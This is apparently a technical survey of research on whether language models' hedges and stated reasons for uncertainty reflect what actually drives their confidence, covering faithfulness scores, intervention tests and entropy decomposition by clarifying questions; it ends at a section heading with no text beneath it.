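# Do the Reasons Language Models Give for Their Uncertainty Match Its Causes?

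## What it means for a stated source of uncertainty to be faithful

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Some of its answers are wrong, so researchers have developed many methods for measuring how uncertain a model is about a particular answer, most of which produce a single number. More recent work also tries to identify where the uncertainty comes from, such as a vague question or a fact the model never learned. A claim about where the uncertainty comes from is called a source attribution. It can come from a formula, from a second model that reads the first one's answers, or from the model itself when a user asks why it is unsure. All of these are causal claims that an experiment can contradict. An attribution has source faithfulness if it names what actually drives the model's confidence.

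*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) uses the trivia question "What was Walter Matthau's first movie?" as an illustration. The accepted answer is *The Kentuckian*, but a model might split its answers between this and *The Gangster* for different reasons. The question may be ambiguous, since "first movie" could mean Matthau's first credited role or his earliest appearance on screen. Evidence may be missing, since the prompt does not include a filmography that would give the answer. Or the model may have learned so little about the subject that it would make mistakes even with some material in the prompt. A user who believes the question is ambiguous should clarify it, one who believes evidence is missing should supply a document, and one who believes the model's knowledge is weak should use another source, such as a reference book or a stronger model.

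Missing evidence and weak knowledge are easy to confuse because a good document often fixes both. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, separate them by testing which fix works. If a model answers wrongly even with the right documents in the prompt, they attribute the failure to limited capability and suggest longer reasoning. If it answers correctly with the documents but wrongly when some are removed, they attribute the failure to missing documents. If it fails on a vague question but succeeds after a clarification, they attribute the failure to ambiguity. In other lists of sources, Taparia and colleagues include the randomness with which a model picks its tokens, where the remedy is to change the sampling settings, and Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, include conflicting evidence.

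If a model gives the wrong reason for its uncertainty, the user may try to fix the wrong problem. Liu and colleagues describe a user who asks for the best yoga class in New York when the prompt contains only a document about classes in London. The model might treat the request as ambiguous and ask whether the user means London. Answering that question would not help the user, because the prompt would still lack a document about New York.

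### Three measures of confidence

The word "confidence" refers to three different quantities in this literature. Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, either by multiplying them or by taking their geometric mean. The geometric mean keeps a long answer from scoring low merely because it is long.

Answer entropy measures how widely a model's answers spread when it is asked the same question many times, and high entropy means low confidence. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, calculate it as −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of samples that give each distinct answer. With logarithms to base 2, ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 bits and an even split between two answers has 1 bit.

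Stated confidence is what the model reports when someone asks, as a number ("90%") or a phrase ("fairly sure").

These can disagree about the same answer. The figures below are invented, but the mechanisms behind them are ordinary.

| Case | Token-probability confidence | Ten sampled answers | Answer entropy | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short answer, many wordings | 0.30 | 10 *The Kentuckian* | 0 bits | 60% |
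| Answer after written reasoning | 0.97 | 5 *The Kentuckian*, 5 *The Gangster* | 1 bit | 90% |

In the top row, the model always means the same film but divides its probability among "The Kentuckian", "It was The Kentuckian" and other wordings, so each wording has a low probability. In the bottom row, the model reasons in writing before it answers. Each token's probability depends on the text before it, so once the reasoning settles on a title, the answer is almost certain to repeat it. Separate runs settle on different titles, though, and this can be seen only by comparing samples. The model generates its stated confidence as further text, in reply to a question about its answer, and not from either calculation.

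Braun and colleagues capture part of this distinction by calling uncertainty first-order when it shows up in the output probabilities and second-order when the model can put it into words. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) adds that a score may be computed from one quantity to estimate another, as when a method uses a model's internal state to predict how much its sampled answers would vary. An attribution therefore has to specify which confidence it explains. For example, "The question is ambiguous" might explain the split samples in the bottom row well without explaining the stated 90% at all.

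### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The oldest way of sorting uncertainty by source divides it into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or chance in the question or the data, so a better model would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more training or information could remove. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) give the standard reason for not taking these categories too literally. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, and for that person the uncertainty is epistemic.

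This problem arises constantly for language models because they can ask questions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a user who asks when the first Harry Potter movie came out, which depends on the country. The uncertainty about this same question is aleatoric if the model must answer at once, because the model cannot reduce it, and epistemic if the model can ask "in which country?" Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept that the label depends on what the model can do, and define epistemic uncertainty as whatever the available experiments can reduce. They measure the share due to a source by the average drop in entropy after the model receives a clarification or other context.

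Some uncertainty fits neither category. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty measures, gives the example of a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. Many answers are right, and a model that knows all of them will spread its probability across them without being ignorant or confused. The paper treats this spread as a separate source of uncertainty, output variability. Specific sources are more useful than the two broad categories for checking an attribution, because a label like "ambiguous question" implies a repair that an experimenter can carry out, while "aleatoric" doesn't until someone has said what counts as reducible.

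### Calibration and source faithfulness

Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is correct across many answers. For example, 70% of the answers to which it attaches 70% confidence should be correct. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that a model could be perfectly calibrated by attaching 60% confidence to every answer and being right 60% of the time, even though nobody could use that confidence to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

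*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) defines faithful calibration as alignment between the confidence a model expresses in words and its intrinsic confidence, which researchers usually estimate from repeated samples. Yona and colleagues propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Faithful calibration doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so a model that confidently repeats a falsehood still counts as faithfully calibrated.

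Both properties concern how much uncertainty there is, and a model can have both while being wrong about why it is uncertain. For example, a model might state 60% confidence on each of a hundred questions and answer sixty correctly, with about six samples in ten agreeing with its answer on each question. If it also says "your question is ambiguous" every time, when the questions are clear and it lacks the knowledge to answer them, the reason it gives is false even though it has both properties. A model could also identify the source of its uncertainty correctly every time but always overstate its confidence.

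Yona and colleagues list tracing the source of uncertainty as an open problem, because a good hedge depends on it. "It depends on what you meant by X" and "I do not recall X" may express the same amount of doubt, but they call for different replies. They also warn that a model might learn the style of hedging without the substance, through a rule such as "hedge whenever the prompt mentions something rare". A model following that rule might hedge about Walter Matthau for reasons unrelated to what it knows.

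The term "faithful" comes from research on explanations in general. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between a faithful explanation, which reflects the reasoning a model actually used, and a merely plausible one. "The question is ambiguous" is nearly always a plausible explanation for uncertainty, because a determined reader can find a second meaning in almost any question. Plausibility is therefore weak evidence that a stated source of uncertainty is the real one.

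### The crossed-repair test

Better evidence comes from intervention, which means deliberately changing one factor while holding the rest as fixed as possible. The experimenter starts with a question the model is unsure about and records the model's confidence and the stated source of its uncertainty. The experimenter then repairs that source and measures confidence again. Next, the experimenter returns to the original question, repairs a source that was not stated, and measures confidence once more. If the attribution is faithful, the first repair should raise confidence more than the second, a requirement called selectivity.

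Suppose a model answers the Matthau question with a stated confidence of 0.50 and gives the ambiguity of "first movie" as its reason. When the experimenter rewrites the question to ask for Matthau's first credited role in a feature film, stated confidence rises to 0.55. When the experimenter instead keeps the original wording and adds a sentence stating that Matthau made his film debut in *The Kentuckian*, it rises to 0.95. Removing the ambiguity had some effect, but supplying the fact raised confidence nine times as much, so the model's explanation was wrong about the main cause of its low confidence.

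A result from one question is weak evidence. A proper test applies both repairs to questions where the uncertainty is attributed to ambiguity and to questions where it is attributed to missing knowledge. The table shows why, using invented average gains in confidence for two models.

| Model and named source | Gain from clarifying | Gain from supplying the fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1, ambiguity | +0.40 | +0.10 |
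| Model 1, missing knowledge | +0.05 | +0.40 |
| Model 2, ambiguity | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Model 2, missing knowledge | +0.40 | +0.10 |

An experimenter who tested only the questions each model attributed to ambiguity would see the same excellent result for both models. But clarification helps Model 2 just as much when it names another source, so its labels are no more informative than random ones. Testing each kind of question with only its matching repair would also be too weak, because a repair that raised confidence on every question would look like a success.

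A difference in strength between the repairs can also make a faithful label look unfaithful. Supplying the fact often comes close to supplying the answer, so it may raise confidence more than clarification does, even on ambiguous questions. Suppose that clarifying adds 0.30 to confidence on questions labelled ambiguous and 0.02 on the others, while supplying the fact adds at least 0.35 on both. Selectivity fails for the ambiguous questions because supplying the fact helps them more, even though the labels predict where clarification will help. It therefore helps to compare the same repair across the two kinds of question, as well as the two repairs on the same question. Starting confidence also matters, because confidence that begins at 0.90 can rise by at most 0.10.

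Repairing one source of uncertainty can also repair another. A clarification such as "I mean the 1955 western" also supplies a fact, and evidence about Matthau's "first credited role" also settles what the question meant. Adding unrelated text of the same length shows how much of the change in confidence comes from having a longer prompt. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) observes that retrieval, or fetching documents for a model to read, adds uncertainty when the material is irrelevant, insufficient or conflicting. So if confidence doesn't rise after a bad document, missing evidence may still have been the source of the uncertainty.

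Sources of uncertainty can also combine. Taparia and colleagues caution that the sources they study are not strictly independent, because an ambiguous prompt can spread probability over several readings, which makes the random choice of tokens matter more. Nan and colleagues allow the label "both" for questions that are ambiguous and also require knowledge the model lacks. For such a question, clarifying the wording or supplying the knowledge may not reduce the uncertainty much on its own, so the experimenter should also try both together.

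Experimenters can also reverse the test by introducing a source of uncertainty instead of repairing one. The dataset behind *Why Don't You Know?* contains matched versions of each question: one with a single correct answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one that lacks the context needed to answer it. Because the versions are similar in topic, format and length, it is easier to attribute a change in confidence to the source the experimenter introduced.

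The test measures changes in the model's confidence, not whether its answer is true. If the experimenter supplied a false document stating that Matthau's first movie was *The Gangster*, confidence might still rise to 0.95, and attributing the uncertainty to missing evidence would pass the test. Liu and colleagues instead label their cases by which repair makes the answer correct. A repair can correct an answer without making the model more confident, or raise its confidence without correcting the answer.

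### Four ways an attribution can fail

A model's stated reason for its uncertainty can explain a different measure of confidence from the one the user cares about. Suppose a model says it is unsure because a question is ambiguous. Clarifying the question might raise its stated confidence from 50% to 90% while its sampled answers remain evenly split. The ambiguity would then explain the stated confidence but not the split in the answers, so a user who wanted to know why the model kept changing its answer would have the wrong explanation.

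A formula that divides uncertainty into parts may not isolate separate sources. *HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026), a paper on models that read images as well as text, gives a condition for ruling this out. Let Δ(R, Q) be the change in the score for source Q after an intervention aimed at source R. The scores separate cleanly only if |Δ(R, R)| is larger than |Δ(R, Q)| for every other source Q. For instance, rewording a vague question should change the ambiguity score more than the knowledge score. If the knowledge score changes just as much, the scores do not separate the two sources, despite their names.

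The factor a model names may have no effect on its confidence. A model that has learned to write "this question could be read in several ways" before any difficult answer will sometimes write it about a question with only one sensible reading. Clarifying the question then doesn't change the model's confidence. Fixing the problem the model named is enough to test for this, but unchanged confidence is weak evidence that the stated reason was wrong unless the clarification actually removed any ambiguity.

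Finally, the uncertainty may come from a factor that the attribution never mentions. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning* cites research by Turpin and colleagues in which a biasing change to the prompt shifts the answer, but the written reasoning doesn't mention the change. For confidence, the unmentioned factor might be a user's hint, an authoritative tone in a document, or the order of the options. This failure is the hardest to rule out because the crossed-repair test compares only the sources that the experimenter thought to repair. An attribution can outperform every alternative tested even if nobody varied the main cause.

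## Does hedging match the model's own uncertainty?

Before asking whether a model gives the right reason for its doubt, researchers can ask something simpler: does it sound doubtful when its answers actually vary? This is faithful calibration, and most work on it uses a measure from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*

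The measure compares two numbers for each assertion in a response. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the assertion, judging only from the response's wording, so "I think he was born in 1961" is less decisive than "He was born in 1961". A second language model estimates this probability in place of a reader. Internal confidence is the share of resampled answers that do not contradict the assertion, so "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" count as agreement.

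Internal confidence is related to answer entropy but differs from it. If six of ten samples match an answer, internal confidence is 0.6 whether the other four all contain the same alternative answer or four different ones. The entropy is about 0.97 bits in the first case and 1.77 bits in the second.

For a response with *n* assertions, the faithfulness score is one minus the average gap:

*F* = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|

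A model that uses the word "certainly" (decisiveness 1) but repeats its answer in only six of ten samples scores 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. If its wording had suggested 60% confidence, it would have scored 1. A hedge so heavy that readers took it to mean 20% confidence would also score 0.6, because the score falls by the size of the gap in either direction.

A plain average of these scores is misleadingly high when the questions are easy. If a model always sounds certain, its average score equals its average internal confidence, which might be 0.9. Yona and colleagues correct for this with conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which sorts responses into ten bins by internal confidence, averages the scores within each bin, and weights every bin equally. A model that always sounds certain gets a cMFG of 0.5.

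A model whose wording doesn't depend on its confidence scores 0.5 if it always sounds certain, and higher if its wording follows some other pattern. Researchers usually read 0.5 as meaning that wording and confidence are unrelated, which is right only in the first case. The values below follow from the formula, assuming confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| How the model chooses its wording | cMFG |
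| --- | --- |
| Always certain | 0.50 |
| Coin toss between "certain" and "impossible" | 0.50 |
| Random decisiveness, all levels equally likely | 0.67 |
| Always "fifty-fifty" | 0.75 |
| Decisiveness equal to internal confidence | 1.00 |

Always saying "fifty-fifty" scores 0.75, because 0.5 differs from the model's confidence by 0.25 on average. No strategy that ignores confidence can score higher. A score clearly above 0.75 is therefore evidence that wording tracks confidence, but a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could come from hedging every answer by the same amount.

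### Asking models to hedge

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions, scoring how well the certainty each model expressed matched its internal confidence. With an ordinary prompt, the models expressed no uncertainty and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain usually made little difference. The best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, a dataset with many questions about obscure people and works. Even in the better cases, decisiveness correlated only weakly with internal confidence, so the models added hedges but didn't reliably attach them to the answers they were less confident in.

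*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 16 models and 10 datasets, including mathematics, science and unanswerable questions. Without an uncertainty prompt, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised scores by up to 0.2, and the wording of the request made little difference. Even with the best prompt for each dataset, the averages reached only 0.50 to 0.62. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets was between −0.22 and 0.23.

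MetaFaith introduces a method of the same name that uses a language model to write system prompts (standing instructions that apply to the whole conversation). The most effective prompts describe the target model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and include examples of hedging language. These prompts raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no uncertainty prompt and by up to 0.24 compared with a basic request to hedge.

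It is less clear how much of this gain comes from better self-monitoring. On PopQA, GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.57 with the basic request and 0.75 with MetaFaith. When the researchers removed the description of self-awareness but kept the hedging advice, the model still scored 0.68 or 0.69, so most of the improvement came from the advice. A model would also score 0.75 by calling every answer fifty-fifty.

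Scores also depend on how the hedging is rated. Liu and colleagues compared automatic decisiveness ratings with human ratings of hedging phrases. Ratings from their chosen judge and prompt had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings, compared with 0.21 for the 2024 scoring set-up. Small differences between scores from different papers therefore mean little.

A model might use "probably" differently from people but consistently, so a user could learn what the word indicates about the model's confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* examines this possibility in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each marker, such as "I think", the researchers calculated the model's average internal confidence in sentences containing it, then used that average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with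 the same marker.

The average error within a dataset was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, and rose to between 0.12 and 0.29 across datasets. Within a dataset, the markers' averages were also close together, with a standard deviation typically only 8% to 29% of their mean. A model's choice of hedge therefore reveals little about its confidence.

The order of the markers looked more stable, as rank correlations between datasets were at least 0.68 for most models. But the researchers had counted "no hedge" as a marker, and removing it cut the correlation from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether a model hedges is therefore a much more dependable signal than which hedge it uses.

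A MetaFaith-style prompt made the markers bunch together even more in all four models tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, their relative spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13. This is consistent with part of MetaFaith's benefit coming from hedging more broadly, but the experiment did not test that explanation directly.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps, called a trace, before answering. Their traces often contain phrases such as "wait" and "maybe", which look like a running report of doubt. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this language matches internal confidence. The study used seven models, including ordinary models for comparison, and five datasets that cover mathematics, science, law and other reasoning.

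They scored the individual steps of each trace and estimated internal confidence in three ways:

- DeepConf uses token probabilities, giving a high value when the model strongly favours a few candidates for the next token.
- RCC combines token probabilities with the model's internal activations and carries doubt forward from earlier steps.
- The sampling method returns to the start of a step, generates ten continuations and counts how many are consistent with the original step.

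The three methods produced different results on the same traces. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small reasoning model, averaged 0.78 with DeepConf, 0.77 with RCC and 0.66 with sampling. It scored higher than the larger QwQ-32B with DeepConf and RCC, but slightly lower with sampling. The correlation between a trace's decisiveness and its confidence was 0.63 with DeepConf and 0.10 with sampling.

These correlations are more informative than the scores. DeepConf's raw values have no fixed upper limit, so the researchers divide them by 8 and cap the result at 1. A different divisor would change the gap between confidence and decisiveness without changing anything about the model, but it would affect a correlation much less.

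Gani and colleagues also use a variant of cMFG, cMFG\*, which averages only over the range of confidence that a model actually shows. This avoids unstable results from empty bins, but a model can then score well without varying its tone. If confidence runs evenly from 0.8 to 1, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.9. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.91 on competition mathematics with RCC, where its average decisiveness was 0.97 and its average confidence was 0.94. This score shows that the model's tone suits its usual level of confidence, but not that it can distinguish its more certain steps from its less certain ones.

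The clearest finding comes from a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version of the same underlying model fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level questions, decisiveness was 0.80 in the ordinary version and 0.46 in the reasoning version, while RCC confidence was slightly higher in the reasoning version (0.89 against 0.84). The reasoning version's faithfulness score was much lower, at 0.53 against 0.82. It had learned to hedge more without becoming less confident, at least as RCC measures confidence. On average, MetaFaith-style prompts left the reasoning models' faithfulness scores almost unchanged.

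This matters for source attribution because traces often mention possible causes of doubt, but a model may write "maybe the question means something else" only because its training traces contained many sentences like it.

### Training models to hedge

Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) has worked better than prompting. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) builds the examples from the model's own answers. The researchers sample ten answers to each question, calculate how often the others contradict each one, and add a hedge from a fixed scale based on that rate. For instance, an answer with internal confidence between 0.55 and 0.70 gets the hedge "likely", and one above 0.90 gets "certain". The model then learns to produce the hedged answers directly.

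Across three models, this raised cMFG on PopQA from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79 when the hedge was a natural part of the sentence. The gains carried over to two other sets of factual questions. The researchers tested the effect on accuracy in one model, where accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Two of the three models passed 0.75, which they could not have done by hedging every answer equally.

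In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a confidence number after every sentence, and training rewards numbers that match the agreement among its samples. The model also predicts how many of its numbers will match. When a response is more faithful than average, training reinforces it more strongly if this prediction was accurate. A second model then turns the numbers into hedges. The table gives average cMFG\* over ten datasets.

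| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the self-prediction | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Full method, confidence as numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Full method, confidence in words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With MetaFaith prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61, so two small models with suitable training outperformed much larger ones. The training used only 2,000 PopQA questions, yet the improvement extended to mathematics and science. The 0.75 benchmark doesn't apply to these cMFG\* scores, but on PopQA the trained models did about equally well at low and high confidence, which a fixed level of hedging could not achieve. Models therefore seem able to learn to match how much uncertainty they express to how much their answers vary.

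### The right amount for the wrong reason

Neither training method teaches the model where its uncertainty comes from. Eikema and colleagues choose each hedge based only on the rate of contradiction. In the reinforcement-learning method, the second model receives the response, a set of hedges suited to each confidence number, and details about the task or user, but no measurement of the uncertainty's source.

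Fine-tuning can even remove information about the source of uncertainty. In one of their examples, Eikema and colleagues asked who directed *Anything Else*. When prompted to express uncertainty, the original model answered Woody Allen but added that it was unsure "if he was the sole director". The fine-tuned model answered that it was "very likely" that Allen directed the film. This answer gives a level of confidence but omits the reason, which an experimenter could have tested. That reason may not have been a good one, though, since four of five sampled answers from the fine-tuned model named Allen, one named somebody else, and none mentioned a second director.

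The faithfulness score cannot distinguish a good reason from a bad one. The replies "I'm 60% sure, because the question is vague" and "I'm 60% sure, because I never learned this" both score 1 if a reader assigns each answer a probability of 0.6 and six of ten samples agree with it. Swapping the reasons, or choosing them by coin toss, would leave both scores at 1. Averaging over more questions doesn't help, because the calculation doesn't use the reason.

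Yona and colleagues (2024) recognized that the source of uncertainty matters for how it is worded, and they tried to exclude ambiguous questions so that they could study missing knowledge alone. Some ambiguous questions remained. Asked who produced "Right Now", a model replied that it wasn't certain which "Right Now" the user meant, then named Andy Johns and Ted Templeman as producers of the Van Halen song. With the ordinary prompt, it had also assumed the Van Halen song but named only Templeman. The title is ambiguous, but the two answers differ even though both are about the same song, which suggests that ambiguity was not the only problem. The score would count the model's explanation as just another hedge.

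The score can also penalise a good reply to an ambiguous question. For the release date of the first Harry Potter film, Yona and colleagues recommend answering that it was 4 November 2001 if the user means the global premiere. This reply rightly sounds certain. But if other samples give the release date in a particular country, the judge may count them as contradictions. Internal confidence would then be low and the reply would look overconfident, even though each date was correct for one reading of the question.

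A model can correctly name the source of its uncertainty and still overstate its confidence. To name sources reliably, though, it must be able to tell whether it is uncertain at all. Otherwise it will give reasons for uncertainty it doesn't have. If it says its uncertainty is "mostly" due to ambiguity, that is correct only if clarifying the question would help more than supplying the missing fact. The model can get this ranking right even if its overall confidence is 20 points too high.

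Faithful calibration is most useful here for measurement, because an experimenter running a crossed-repair test may have only the model's stated confidence to go on. If stated confidence doesn't follow the agreement among samples, a clarification could make every sample agree without changing the model's wording, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that ambiguity had played no part. The kind of training described above makes this mistake less likely. But even a cMFG of 0.78 leaves an average gap of 0.22 between wording and internal confidence, so an experimenter could easily miss a modest effect on a single question.

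## Splitting uncertainty by clarifying the question

A model can hedge by the right amount without giving a reason for its uncertainty. Instead of asking the model for the reason, researchers can vary one factor, such as the wording of the question, and calculate how much of the answer entropy comes from that variation. The result is a decomposition, which divides the total uncertainty into parts and assigns each part to a source. The parts always add up to the total, even if some are assigned to the wrong source.

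### Varying the model

The classical decomposition varies the model. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set it out for Bayesian neural networks. These hold a probability distribution over their weights (the numbers a network learns in training) instead of one fixed set. Each plausible set of weights, θ, gives its own probabilities for the answer *Y* to an input *x*, and the network's overall prediction is the average of them. The entropy of that average splits in two:

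*H*(*Y* | *x*) = E[*H*(*Y* | *x*, θ)] + *I*(*Y*; θ | *x*)

The term E[*H*(*Y* | *x*, θ)] is the average entropy of the separate predictions. It would remain even if we knew the right weights, so it counts as aleatoric. The term *I*(*Y*; θ | *x*) is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which is large when different weights give different answers. More training data would narrow the range of plausible weights and reduce this disagreement, so this term counts as epistemic.

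An experiment can test whether mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. The mutual information for an input is how much the network can expect to learn about its weights from seeing the true answer, so new data should be most useful where this term is high. Depeweg and colleagues let networks choose their own training data in three artificial problems. After 150 rounds, networks that chose by mutual information predicted new data better than those that chose by total entropy in two of the problems, and about equally well in the third.

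Doing the same with a large language model is rarely practical. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out that a Bayesian network needs a different training procedure, while an ensemble needs several separately trained models. Most users can't do either with a commercial model because they have no access to its weights. An easier substitute is to keep one model and change the worked examples in its prompt. Hou and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT and five sets of examples, but the aleatoric term averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions.

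### Varying the question

Their alternative, input clarification ensembling, keeps the model fixed and varies the question. It has five steps:

1. A clarification model writes several versions of the question, each with an added condition that settles on one reading. If it finds no ambiguity, it returns the question unchanged.
2. The answering model answers each version ten times.
3. A language model groups answers that mean the same thing. The share of samples in each group gives a probability distribution for each version.
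4. The researchers average these distributions into a pooled one, whose entropy is the total uncertainty.
5. They average the entropies of the separate distributions and subtract the result from the total. The difference is the mutual information between the answer and the clarification, *C*.

The formula has the same shape as the classical one, with *C* in place of θ:

*H*(*Y* | *x*) = *I*(*Y*; *C* | *x*) + E[*H*(*Y* | *x*, *C*)]

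This time the mutual information is called aleatoric, because it measures how much the answer depends on what the user meant. The average entropy that remains after clarification is called epistemic, because clarification should have removed the ambiguity.

Suppose two clarifications of the question about Walter Matthau's first movie are equally likely. When the question specifies his first credited role, the model answers *The Kentuckian* with probability 0.9 and *The Gangster* with probability 0.1. When it specifies his earliest appearance on screen, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging these distributions gives each film a probability of 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each clarified question has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.469 bits. The other 0.531 bits come from the difference between the model's answers under the two readings.

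Now suppose the question stays fixed but two equally plausible models answer it, one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other with 0.1 and 0.9. All the numbers are the same as before, but the labels on the two parts of the uncertainty are swapped.

| Quantity | Bits | Label with two clarifications | Label with two models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement between the two | 0.531 | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
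| Average entropy within each | 0.469 | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Total | 1.000 | | |

The label therefore depends on what the researchers varied, not on the answer probabilities. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) proves in two lines that uncertainty can be split this way by any variable the answer might depend on. For example, splitting it by the order of the examples in the prompt would still give two parts that add up to the total.

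The disagreement term reflects a particular factor, the one that varied, while the remainder covers everything else. After clarification, the remainder may contain missing knowledge, ambiguity that the clarification model overlooked, the spread of answers to a question with several right ones, or the randomness in choosing tokens, which Taparia and colleagues treat as a separate source. Hou and colleagues accept that the remainder estimates epistemic uncertainty only if ambiguous input is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they concentrate on the disagreement term. That condition fails for the question "Will this fair coin land heads?" The wording is clear and a good model's answers should split evenly, so the whole bit of uncertainty would be counted as epistemic even though the model lacks no relevant knowledge.

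The method's handling of refusals makes the remainder an even weaker measure of missing knowledge. If the model says it has no information in every sampled reply to a clarified question, the method discards that clarification as invalid. If only some replies are refusals, the method divides their probability equally among the other answers. A model that refuses nine times and guesses once would therefore have an entropy of zero, because the single guess receives all the probability.

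### Detecting ambiguous questions

Hou and colleagues mainly tested whether the disagreement term is higher for ambiguous questions. They had GPT-3.5 answer 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of real questions that annotators had marked as ambiguous or clear. They also built AmbigInst, a set of simple tasks in which some instructions are obviously incomplete, such as one to arrange objects "in ascending order" without saying whether by size, weight or price. The table gives each score's AUROC for detecting ambiguity.

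| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer entropy for the original question | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| The model's stated probability that the question is ambiguous | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Aleatoric term from varying the worked examples | 0.54 | |
| Disagreement, clarifications by a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | |
| Disagreement, clarifications by a GPT model | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Disagreement, clarifications from the dataset | 0.90 | 0.97 |

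Answer entropy barely distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones in AmbigQA, so the decomposition added information. Its success depended heavily on the clarifications. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after reading the relevant Wikipedia pages, and if the clarification model misses them, the method has no alternative readings of the question to compare.

Reruns by other groups produced lower scores. Walha and colleagues got 0.63 on AmbigQA with Phi-4 as the answering model and 0.60 with LLaMA 4 Maverick. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) reports scores between 0.61 and 0.65 with GPT-4 and three newer models. The prompts and sample sizes differed from those in the original study, so the newer models may not be the reason for the drop.

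With small samples, chance alone can produce apparent disagreement between clarifications. Lee and colleagues used three clarifications with five answers each. If the model gives either of two answers to a clear question with probability 0.5, whatever the clarification, the true disagreement is zero. But five answers can't split evenly, and they often split four to one by chance, so the entropy within each version averages 0.83 bits. The entropy of the pooled fifteen answers averages 0.95 bits. The formula attributes the difference of about 0.12 bits to ambiguity, even though the question is clear. This bias may contribute to the average disagreement of 0.28 that Hou and colleagues found for clear questions, compared with 0.67 for ambiguous ones.

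In another experiment, Hou and colleagues clarified each question and reran the whole method on the clarified versions. The disagreement term fell sharply, as we would expect from this intervention if the attribution were faithful. But the same model clarified the questions in both rounds, so the fall mainly shows that it found less to clarify the second time. The researchers didn't check whether supplying a missing fact would also lower the term.

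They also used the total uncertainty to predict wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.72 on factual questions and 0.90 on school mathematics problems. For this test, the "clarifications" were only paraphrases. Disagreement between paraphrases normally measures sensitivity to wording, although a paraphrase can settle an ambiguity by accident. One of the mathematics problems is ambiguous in this way. John spends 6 hours boating, 3 hours swimming and 6 hours watching shows, and "this was 30% of the time he spent". He spends 40% of his time sightseeing. "This" could mean only the shows, which gives 8 hours of sightseeing, or all three activities, which gives 20, the only answer the dataset accepts.

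### The total differs from the model's own entropy

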